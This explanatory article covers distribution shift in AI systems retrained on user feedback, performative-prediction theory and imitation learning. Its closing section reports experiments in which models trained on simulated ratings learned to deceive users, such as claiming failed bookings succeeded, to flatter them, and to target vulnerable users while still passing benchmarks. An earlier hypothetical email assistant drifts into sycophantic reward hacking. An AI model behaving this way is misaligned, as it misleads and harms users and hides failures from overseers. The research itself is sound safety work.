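# Distribution shift between validation and deployment in AI systems that learn from human interaction

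## What changes when a system keeps learning from its users

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers tested an AI system on and the cases it handles in use. Almost every deployed system faces it. For example, a spam filter tested on last year's spam has to classify this year's. Some systems also keep changing after release because their developers retrain them on user behavior, such as ratings, replies and corrections. A test before release covers one version of such a system with one set of users. Afterwards, the system and its users both change, partly in response to each other.

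### Training, validation and deployment

A machine-learning model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (an email draft, a scan) into an output (a suggested sentence, a diagnosis). Training adjusts the weights to improve some score on a set of examples. When the goal of training is to raise a number, such as one computed from thumbs-up clicks, that number is called the reward signal. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model that the developer can test, release or restore. Validation is the measurement a developer does before release to decide whether a checkpoint is good enough. Deployment is the period when real users have access to the checkpoint.

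A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold other examples back for testing. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a safety-engineering workflow in which independent testers must also verify the model before anyone deploys it.

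A held-back test measures performance on new examples from the same source as the old ones. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a single percentage can represent. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across all similar questions, and it has a larger margin of error because the test questions are only a sample of them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

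Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the test, and users may ask other kinds. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses the term "external validity" for whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances, times and workflows of actual use. Engineers of autonomous vehicles address this by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions for which they make safety claims. According to Hodge and colleagues, nobody can assume that the guarantees hold outside it. For example, a car designed for American roads is outside its domain in Britain. It is much less clear what such a specification would contain for a chat assistant that anyone may use for anything.

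### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify distribution shift by which part of the relationship between inputs (*x*) and their correct answers (*y*) has changed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(*x*) changes while the right answer for any given input, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. This happens when a camera system trained on daytime pictures is used at night, since a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in the dark. In label shift, the frequency of the answers P(*y*) changes while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(*x* | *y*), stays the same. During a flu epidemic, more of the coughing patients have flu, but flu causes the same cough as before. In concept shift, the right answer for a given input, P(*y* | *x*), changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of soft drinks, whose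 everyday name differs between regions of the United States.

The three kinds of shift need different remedies. Under covariate shift, a developer can give each old test case the weight P_use(*x*) / P_test(*x*), so that kinds of input that are common in use count for more. This requires only unlabelled inputs from live use, but it fails for any input that had no chance of appearing in the test. A developer can also correct for label shift if the model was reasonably accurate to begin with, by using its known error rates for each category and the average of its live predictions to estimate how common each answer has become. Correcting for concept shift requires collecting new right answers. Dive into Deep Learning describes an extreme case in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, so the inputs don't reveal the change. With an assistant, the nearest equivalent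 is a change in what users count as a good answer, which a log of their requests may not show.

### Different users, changed habits, new versions

These categories describe the form of a shift but not its cause. When a system keeps learning from its users, a shift can have three distinct causes: the real users are different people from the test users, users change their behavior in response to the system, and the developer changes the system.

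Even data that researchers treat as realistic often comes from a population that doesn't match a system's users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with those in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their data in exchange for free access to GPT models. WildChat over-represented highly proficient "power" users and contained a large share of automated requests. Developers have nevertheless used it to train models and build benchmarks. Among Copilot users, simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individuals hardly changed their habits over those months; most of the shift came from newcomers who differed from earlier adopters. A test panel recruited at launch can therefore stop representing a system's users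 even if the panel members' own habits stay the same.

Other evidence shows users adapting a good deal. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing instructions to an image generator, and randomly gave them either the older DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. People with the newer model came closer to the target. The researchers then ran the instructions written for the old model through the new one. If Q(model, instructions) is the quality of the result, the total gain splits into two parts:

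- the model's share, Q(new, old instructions) − Q(old, old instructions), which was 51% of the gain;
- the users' share, Q(new, new instructions) − Q(new, old instructions), which was 49%.

A validation test that replayed old inputs would have missed about half of the improvement. The part it missed was beneficial here, but in another system it could be harmful. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer help predict who will repay.

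Incentives probably explain part of why Copilot users kept their habits while Jahani's image-makers adapted within minutes. Jahani's participants saw the target beside each attempt, had to try at least ten times, and could triple their pay by doing well. The arrival of a new model may matter too. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and found that they settled into ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions, but that those who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to explore again. The study is observational, and its population is the unusual one just described. If the pattern is general, each new version weakens the habits that the developer's last measurements relied on.

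A system's output also influences how its users write. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who had seen an AI suggestion wrote answers closer to it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment than people who had not. A developer who trains on users' writing is therefore training on some text that the model itself influenced.

When a system keeps learning after deployment, its own updates become an additional cause of distribution shift. Once a new checkpoint replaces the old one, the old test result describes a model that is no longer in use. In *What changes after deployment?*, Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026) survey small devices that learn on their own chips and note that developers cannot validate such systems before they operate in the field. Feedback-induced shift is distribution shift that the system itself causes when people's responses to its outputs become its next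 training data. In predictive policing, the textbook case, a model sends patrols to one neighbourhood, the patrols record more crime there, and the next version sends more patrols. The formal theory of such loops is called performative prediction, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines as model-driven decisions altering the process that generates future data.

### What a system can learn from

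Ratings are the simplest signal from users, but a thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read, and most developers cannot tell which.

Follow-up messages hold more. The scheme in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) has one category for praise and four for dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points it out and supplies the correction, or asks for missing information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn such replies into training data without any ratings. Their method takes the model's original answer *y* to a conversation *x* and computes how probable each word-fragment (token) of it was. It then shows the same model the user's reply *o* and computes the probabilities again. The training signal for token *i* is

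log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎),

where π is the model's probability and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ the answer up to that point. Suppose a user demands a bare yes or no, the model adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains. The explanatory words become less probable in hindsight, and training pushes them down. After training on 14,000 real conversations, one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of answers. A smaller one gained more on that test and lost a little on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These are benchmark scores, so they leave open how users would have received the retrained models.

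Users often don't express dissatisfaction in words that a log could record. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) most commonly dealt with an irrelevant answer by ending the conversation, and some found it hard to explain what was wrong. Silence therefore doesn't show whether a user was satisfied. Detailed replies can also be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the observation that one message may combine a correction with a separate request, and only some of that content should change how the model treats other users.

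Writing and coding tools can also record whether people accept, edit or delete a suggestion. This takes no effort from the user, but people in a hurry accept text that is only passable. Demonstrations and full corrections, in which someone produces the right output, provide much more information but take more work. Outcome records show what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid or a patient recovered. They arrive late, and the system's own decisions affect them. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer mostly observes the performance of people it hired.

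Stored memory changes a system's behaviour without changing its weights. The system keeps earlier conversations and feeds them back in as context, so two people using the same checkpoint may get different responses. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice every day for five days from language models with or without such memory. Several of the changes in how people dealt with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. A single-session test would miss these changes even if the model had no memory.

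Developers can update a model continuously (after each interaction) or in periodic batches. The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues can run either way, but their results on real conversations came from a batch of logs produced by other models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4). Those logs were not on-policy data, which come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Batch updates let developers examine a fixed checkpoint before users receive it, while continuous updates leave no pause for this. Most of the available evidence concerns batches.

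### A writing assistant from first test to first retraining

Suppose a company sells an assistant for drafting emails. It tests version 1 on 1,000 drafts by paid testers, of which 90% are short work messages and 10% are long, delicate letters. The assistant gives good advice on 95% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones, or 91.5% overall. This is above the pass mark of 90%, so the company releases version 1.

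Real customers write short messages without help and bring the hard letters, so half of live drafts are long. The success rate is now 77.5%. The model and the users' habits haven't changed, so this is pure covariate shift. If the company had known the live mix, it could have weighted each short test draft by 0.56 and each long one by 5, and the old test would also have given 77.5%.

Customers then change their behavior in response to the assistant. Once they find that it guesses their purpose, they stop stating it, so their requests become vaguer than any in the test. Some dislike criticism of their drafts and leave. Others borrow the assistant's stock phrases until recipients begin to find them canned, so customers start deleting sentences that testers marked as good, a change known as concept shift.

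Suppose a company retrains its model on users' thumbs-up clicks after a month of deployment. Some experimental evidence suggests that this would favour sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several personas and had 198 people revise emails with its feedback, while 200 others discussed policy questions with it. The persona instructed to put accuracy before agreement kept 81.9% accuracy when challenged on factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the model's default behaviour. But participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying, and the finished emails were of similar quality whichever persona had helped. Training on such ratings might not favour ever more sycophancy, though, since the openly flattering personas scored no better than the default.

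Version 2 therefore praises a complaint letter whose writer forgot to ask for a refund, where version 1 would have pointed this out. Approval rises, but the letters are no better. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The company repeats its original test, which is still 90% short messages, and version 2 passes. Customers who no longer receive criticism then stop asking for it, and the next month's training data contain fewer examples of criticism.

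To find out what went wrong, the company could use Jahani's method and run both versions on the old and new drafts. Comparing the versions on the same drafts isolates the effect of the update, and comparing the drafts under the same version shows the effect of the users. The company would have to follow the same individuals over time to tell whether that effect came from new customers or from existing customers changing their habits.

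### What each kind of evidence can answer

Companies rarely publish all four of those numbers, so evidence on the gap comes from several partial sources. Researchers can prove mathematically when repeated retraining stabilizes and when it does not, given assumptions about how people respond. Training experiments often use a user simulator, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user. These experiments can show that a reward signal is able to produce a fault, but not how often the fault occurs among real people, so researchers also compare simulators with human participants directly. Incident reports, such as those on the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, cover only the failures that reached the public and that somebody noticed.

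Developers can measure a released system at scale using production traffic, meaning its real requests and conversations. The cleanest method is an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results, usually over a short period and on metrics the company chose. Hospitals record outcomes that do not depend on anyone's approval of the software. But clinicians who act on a warning may prevent the event it predicted, which can make an accurate model look wrong. A holdout group, people deliberately left unaffected by the system, would show what happens without it. Forecasts made from logged conversations and checked after release give the most direct evidence of whether a developer could have predicted what happened.

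A developer needs that last kind of knowledge before deciding on the next update. The developer may have to present it in an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the argument proves wrong, the developer can try to roll the system back to an earlier checkpoint, but this will not return users to their earlier habits.

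## Mathematical results on models that change their own data

When a company repeatedly retrains a model on its users' responses, each update may change the users' behavior less than the one before, until both model and users stop changing, or it may change their behavior more. The theory of performative prediction gives exact answers about which will happen in simplified systems. The answers depend mostly on how strongly the data respond to a change in the model.

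### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built the theory around one new object. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and *z* for one case that it handles, usually an input together with its outcome. Ordinary machine-learning theory assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use. The distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of cases that arises once people have responded to it. If the loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on case *z*, its performative risk is

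PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* coming from D(θ).

This is the model's average loss on the cases that result from its own release. A test before release instead measures the average loss of θ on cases from D(θ₀), where θ₀ is whatever was in use when the developer collected the data. The gap between validation and deployment is the difference between these two averages.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(θ*), the distribution that θ* produces. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can check stability with the data at hand, but checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative model.

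### When retraining settles down

Repeated retraining means releasing a model, collecting the data that result, fitting the best model to those data and releasing that one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges under a condition on three quantities:

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε*d* apart. (The measure here is the "earth mover's" distance, the least average distance one has to shift the cases to turn one distribution into the other.)
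- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Moving either the model or a case by one unit changes the slope by at most β.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. It has to be positive, so that the loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point, and after *k* rounds the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the initial distance. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. This ratio is below 1, so each round of retraining changes the model less than the previous round did.

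If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss that is linear in θ and show that retraining then jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the feedback. Retraining can also fail to converge when the outcome changes abruptly with the prediction. If the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable model exists. Such jumps occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin schools, where a student's chance of graduating rises abruptly once the predicted chance falls below the cutoff for extra help.

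The curvature condition also excludes large neural networks, whose loss has many local minima instead of one, so the theorem is at best an analogy for a chat assistant.

### A worked example

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them longer. In the simplest version, there is one video and the model is a single number θ, the predicted minutes. The actual viewing time *y* has mean 10 + 0.5θ and variance 4, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(*y* − θ)². Before release, no prediction affects viewing, so the mean is 10. The best model is then θ = 10, and its expected loss is half the variance, or 2.

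After release, the mean rises to 15. The model's prediction is now 5 minutes too low on average, and its expected loss is ½(4 + 5²) = 14.5. Retraining moves θ to 15, but the higher prediction raises the mean to 17.5, so the loss is ½(4 + 2.5²) = 5.125. With repeated retraining, θ approaches 20, where the prediction equals the mean it produces. For this loss, β and γ are both 1, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the distance from 20 halves each round.

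With 1.2 in place of 0.5, the condition fails and retraining diverges. A stable point still exists at θ = −50, but each round of retraining moves the model further from it.

| Version | θ at feedback 0.5 | Loss in test | Loss in use | θ at feedback 1.2 | Loss in test | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 14.5 | 10 | 2 | 74 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 5.125 | 22 | 2 | 105.7 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 2 | 2.78 | 36.4 | 2 | 151.3 |
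| 4 | 18.75 | 2 | 2.20 | 53.7 | 2 | 217.0 |

Before releasing each version, the company tests it on held-back data from the period it was fitted to, so every version gets a test result of 2, whether the feedback is dying out or growing without limit.

The sequence of versions is more informative. Hardt shows that the strength of the feedback in a linear model like this one can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. The model moved by 5 and then by 2.5, so the feedback is 2.5/5 = 0.5. Without feedback the mean would be 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, so the stable point is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. The company could set the model to 20 directly, but this works only if nothing else changes during the two rounds. If a passing fashion adds one minute to viewing times in the second round, the versions are 10, 15 and 18.5, and the estimated feedback is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The company would then set the model to 26.7,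 although the true stable point is still 20.

Feedback can also be negative. For example, a forecast of light traffic can attract drivers to a road, or a clinician's response to a warning can prevent the predicted event. With −0.5 in place of 0.5, the model goes from 10 to 5, then to 7.5, then to 6.25, and eventually settles at 6.67.

Uncertainty estimates also become less reliable after release. If viewing times follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval of 10 ± 3.9 minutes calculated before release contains only about 29% of viewing times afterwards. Conformal prediction uses held-back cases to set the width of an interval so that it contains the right answer a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies when such intervals are valid again on the distribution that repeated retraining finally reaches. Validity on that distribution does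 not guarantee validity for the intermediate versions, which people use while the system is settling.

### Stable, optimal and good for users

At θ = 20 the expected loss is 2, the same as before release, so a chart of prediction error would show no change even though people now watch for 20 minutes instead of 10. The loss also doesn't measure whether the extra ten minutes benefit them. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) identifies a related omission in the basic framework, which always has some model in use and so doesn't define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. The example allows that comparison because it fixes the pre-release mean at 10 minutes. A company whose system has run for years would need a holdout group to find that number.

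Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers because the data that a stable model produces never contradict it. A lender that charges high interest to people it considers risky makes them more likely to default, and the defaults then confirm its estimate of their risk. The email assistant described earlier could reach a similar state once its customers stop asking for criticism.

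An optimal model is not obviously a better target than a stable one. The two coincide in the watch-time example because the feedback shifts the mean without changing the spread. They differ in a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. A feature *X* is either +1 or −1, the chance of heads is ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*, and the model predicts ½ + θ*X*. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.2. When *X* is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 62.5%, and heads come up 62.5% of the time. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, and heads come up 63.3% of the time. The optimal model is overconfident, but its loss is slightly lower because its exaggerated predictions bias the coin further, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

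Hardt and Mendler-Dünner generalize this by splitting performative risk in two. If φ is the model now in use, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on distribution D. The first term falls when the model fits people as they currently are, which the authors call learning. The bracket falls when the model changes people into a population on which it does better, which they call steering. A developer who minimizes the total has a reason to do both. Whether training actually discovers ways to steer people is something that experiments with simulated users can test.

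When feedback is weak, the choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters little. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2*L*ε/γ of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When feedback is strong, this guarantee is too loose to help, and Farina and Perdomo note that a stable model can even have the highest performative risk of all. The watch-time example shows how this can happen if the feedback is 1.2 and the company limits predictions to between 0 and 100 minutes. The sixth retraining brings θ to 100, where it stays because the mean viewing time is then 130 minutes and 100 is the closest permitted prediction. The expected loss is 452, which is higher than any other permitted model would have had after its own release. A model that always predicted 0 would have had a loss of 52.

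### Feedback above the threshold

The stable point is easy to calculate when a model has a single parameter, even if retraining moves away from it, but not when the model has many. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that just above the threshold, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, which computer scientists believe no fast method can do in general. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is linear. The paper also proves, without relying on that belief, that any method needs exponentially many rounds of fitting in the worst case. Replacing plain retraining with a cleverer procedure would therefore not remove the difficulty in general.

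Two results from 2026 get around this by changing what the developer asks for. Hardt adds regularization, here a penalty δ on large predictions, to the loss. The update in the diverging example becomes

θ_next = (10 + 1.2θ)/(1 + δ),

which converges for any δ above 0.2. With δ = 0.5 it settles at 33.3 minutes. The true mean is then 50, so the model is stable under the penalized loss and wrong by almost 17 minutes. Hardt accepts this. What survives retraining, in his account, is the ranking of the videos by their intrinsic quality, while the absolute numbers do not. Anagnostides and colleagues are more wary, and warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

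The ranking result also requires feedback to be equally strong for every video. Under Hardt's own formula for unequal feedback, the ranking can fail. Suppose there is no penalty and people would watch one video for 12 minutes on its merits and another for 10. If the first has feedback of 0.2, it settles at 12/(1 − 0.2) = 15 minutes. If the second has feedback of 0.5, it settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 minutes and ranks above the first. On a real platform, some material surely responds more to promotion than other material, so unequal feedback seems to me the normal case.

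Farina and Perdomo propose using a mixture of models. Suppose a company trains each new version on all the data so far, keeps every version, and gives each user one at random. For suitable losses, no single model would have done much better than the mixture on the data the mixture produced, and the gap tends to zero as versions accumulate. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. In the example where the outcome jumps at ½, the mixture concentrates just below ½, which is optimal. But the guarantee only compares models on data the mixture has already produced. In the capped watch-time example, the procedure still climbs to 100 minutes, only more slowly.

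Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models that train partly on their own output. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the difference between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round, assuming unlimited data. If all the old machine-written text is kept as well, with the same proportions, the difference after *t* rounds falls only roughly as *t* to the power −0.1, so shrinking it tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. The fresh text must also be independent of the model, so a developer who counts everything that users of an AI writing tool produce as fresh will overestimate how much of the data stabilizes the model.

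### Users who respond slowly

The basic distribution map assumes that people respond fully to the current model and that earlier models have no effect. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the new distribution depends on both the current model and the previous distribution. Drivers may respond to a navigation app within hours, but loan applicants may take years to work out what a lender rewards.

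Early measurements are too favourable when people respond slowly. In version 1 of the watch-time model, with feedback of 0.5, if a fifth of the people who have not yet responded do so each month, the expected loss after one month is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 14.5 = 4.5. After five months it is 10.4, and it continues towards 14.5 although the company has changed nothing. A month-long A/B test would detect only a fifth of the eventual increase in loss.

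Farina and Perdomo extend their result to this setting and let the data depend in any way on the whole history of releases. This generality weakens the conclusion. On average, the sequence of versions does about as well as any fixed model would have done on the same data, but the versions and the users may never stabilize.

### Errors that build up within a session

The results so far apply when each person receives one prediction. When a system holds a conversation or drives a car, its output at one step affects its input at the next, so distribution shift can build up within a session even without retraining. The clearest results concern imitation learning, in which a model learns from recordings to copy a human expert's actions.

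The recordings contain only situations that the expert got into. Suppose the model chooses a wrong action in a fraction ε of them (an error rate here, unrelated to sensitivity), a session has *T* steps, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier theorem of Ross and Bagnell, by which the model's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a test on the recordings suggests *T*ε = 1 mistake per session. The bound is 100, the largest total penalty possible in a session, so it doesn't rule out a mistake at every step.

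Actual losses can reach a large fraction of the worst-case bound. A car that leaves the road with probability 1% at each step, and never gets back because it has no recordings of the roadside to learn from, would spend an average of 37 out of 100 steps off the road. Ross and colleagues also cite a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It has the correct previous item in training, but only its own last answer in use. By their formula, a 1% error rate then produces about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

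In their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the developer lets the model act, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the model reached, adds those answers to the data, retrains on everything and repeats. The extra loss is then at most *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In the example, the bound falls from 100 to 1 if mistakes are easy to undo and *u* is 1, or to 5 if *u* is 5. But if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the session, *u* is of order *T* and the method guarantees no improvement. The ε in this bound is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, which may be harder to keep at 1% than the error rate on an expert's recordings. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

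DAgger's guarantee gives a precise reason to prefer on-policy data. The logs that Kleine Buening and colleagues used record situations that other models led users into. DAgger also needs the right action for each situation, which a written correction sometimes supplies but a thumbs-down doesn't. The guarantee assumes that the expert's answer to a given situation never changes, so the only shift is covariate shift. It no longer applies when users' idea of a good answer changes with the model.

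### Estimating the response before release

Developers rarely know the distribution map D, which gives the data that each model would lead to. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responded to a range of models, and experiments usually add an invented response to existing data. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, for example, applicants from a real credit dataset shift their features in proportion to the model's weights. The theorems therefore establish what would follow from a given sensitivity, but the sensitivity of actual products is mostly unmeasured.

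Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask what a developer would have to record in order to estimate the response in advance. Companies commonly store features *X* and outcomes *Y*. They also need Ŷ, the prediction that each person received. The aim is to estimate

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features *x* if the system gave them prediction ŷ. The "do" means that someone sets the prediction instead of merely observing it. With this function a developer can insert a new model's predictions and calculate the outcomes before releasing it. For linear feedback of strength *a* and half the squared error, the extra loss of a retrained model is ½*a*² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. For version 2 of the watch-time model this is ½ × 0.25 × 25 = 3.125, precisely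 the rise from 2 in the test to 5.125 in use.

Developers need to record predictions to measure their effect on outcomes, but these records are often not enough. Under version 1, everyone received a prediction of 10 and the mean was 15. A mean of 10 + 0.5θ and a constant mean of 15 with no feedback both fit these data. More generally, if the prediction is a fixed function of the features, the developer cannot separate the prediction's effect from the features' effects without further assumptions.

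Randomization solves this most directly. Suppose the company gives half its users a prediction of 9 and the other half 11, and the mean outcomes are 14.5 and 15.5. Outcomes differ by 1 when predictions differ by 2, so the feedback is 0.5. With 800 people in each group, the standard error of that estimate is 0.05, easily small enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1.2. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the feedback can also be estimated in two other situations. If a system sorts people into categories, the developer can compare people just above a cutoff with people just below it. And if the deployed model is more complicated than the true relationship between features and outcomes, its predictions vary in ways that the features' direct effect cannot reproduce. Both alternatives require the effects of features and predictions to be additive.

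All of these estimates are local. Predictions between 9 and 11 reveal little about what happens at 20 unless the response is a straight line, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the estimates only for small updates. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) proposes learning the response from data on people's behaviour without assuming a particular formula, since a wrong formula can lead to the wrong model. The logging method also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own prediction. This is doubtful on a video platform, where making one video more prominent makes another less so. Some companies cannot randomize at all, such as lenders that face legal limits on assigning interest rates at random.

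The problem is harder for an assistant because its output is text rather than a number. Its developer would have to log the full response, the version that wrote it, the probability that the user received that version, and what the user did next. The developer would then have to choose which property of the response to study, such as how critical it was. Farina and Perdomo's random mixture of versions would provide some of the necessary variation as a by-product.

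## Training experiments with simulated users

A model can lower its measured loss by steering people, but it won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Testing this on real users would mean releasing one version after another and watching for harm. Researchers have therefore used simulated users, which make many rounds of feedback and retraining practical without exposing real people to the resulting models.

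### A loop of simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to behave safely. Their results describe the models of that time. Another language model wrote about 128,000 openings for conversations, and each round of training then had four steps:

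1. The current model answered 160 simulated users, each with a different opening.
2. A language model playing the user rated each conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The ten best-rated conversations counted as thumbs-up and the ten worst as thumbs-down.
4. Training made the model's answers in the thumbs-up conversations more probable and those in the thumbs-down conversations less probable.

The next round then used the retrained model, so the data were always on-policy. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) suits user feedback because it needs only a good or bad label for a single answer, while many other training methods need someone to compare two answers. The researchers continued until ratings stopped rising and evaluated the checkpoint with the highest rating, which is the one a company relying on ratings would release.

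They used four settings, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling, smoking and flight booking.

In therapy-talk, users describe a temptation and hope to be told they can give in to it. The model learned to encourage them. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever.

In the booking-assistance experiment, the model has a booking tool that always fails. Users can't see the failure, but they give poor ratings when they hear about it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to ask for further details as if nothing had happened, or to talk users out of the booking.

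In the action-advice setting, simulated users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time. The simulation assumes that those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. In the fourth setting, political questions, the model already tended to agree with users before training, and afterward it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

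Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The ratings alone overcame the model's safety training, without any instruction to deceive or flatter anyone.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

These runs assumed that every user rewards the harmful answer. That is plausible for a hidden booking error but much less so for therapy, where many people would value an honest warning. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups, of which only the vulnerable one rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received notes that described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

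In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the notes no longer described anyone as "gullible" and differed only in the user's favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model still learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible had made the model more careful at first.

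Harm of this kind is easy to miss in an average score. Suppose a developer tests two versions on 1,000 typical users, of whom 20 are vulnerable. The old version gives harmful advice to 15 users at random, or 1.5%. The new version gives it to 18 of the 20 vulnerable users and no one else, or 1.8%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the developer cannot tell the versions apart. But the rate among vulnerable users has risen from about 1.5% to 90%, and a test on those 20 users alone would have clearly shown the increase.

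Public benchmarks may not include any vulnerable users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. One sycophancy test uses quiz questions with a hint about the user's opinion, and the other uses requests for feedback on poems, arguments and solutions. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model even when every training user had been vulnerable, and when 2% had been, the differences disappeared.

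The researchers also had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, the model nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the case notes. When the researchers changed the same user's notes to suggest independence, the model's reasoning and advice became sound. A developer who read a random sample of such reasoning would therefore see mostly sound reasoning.

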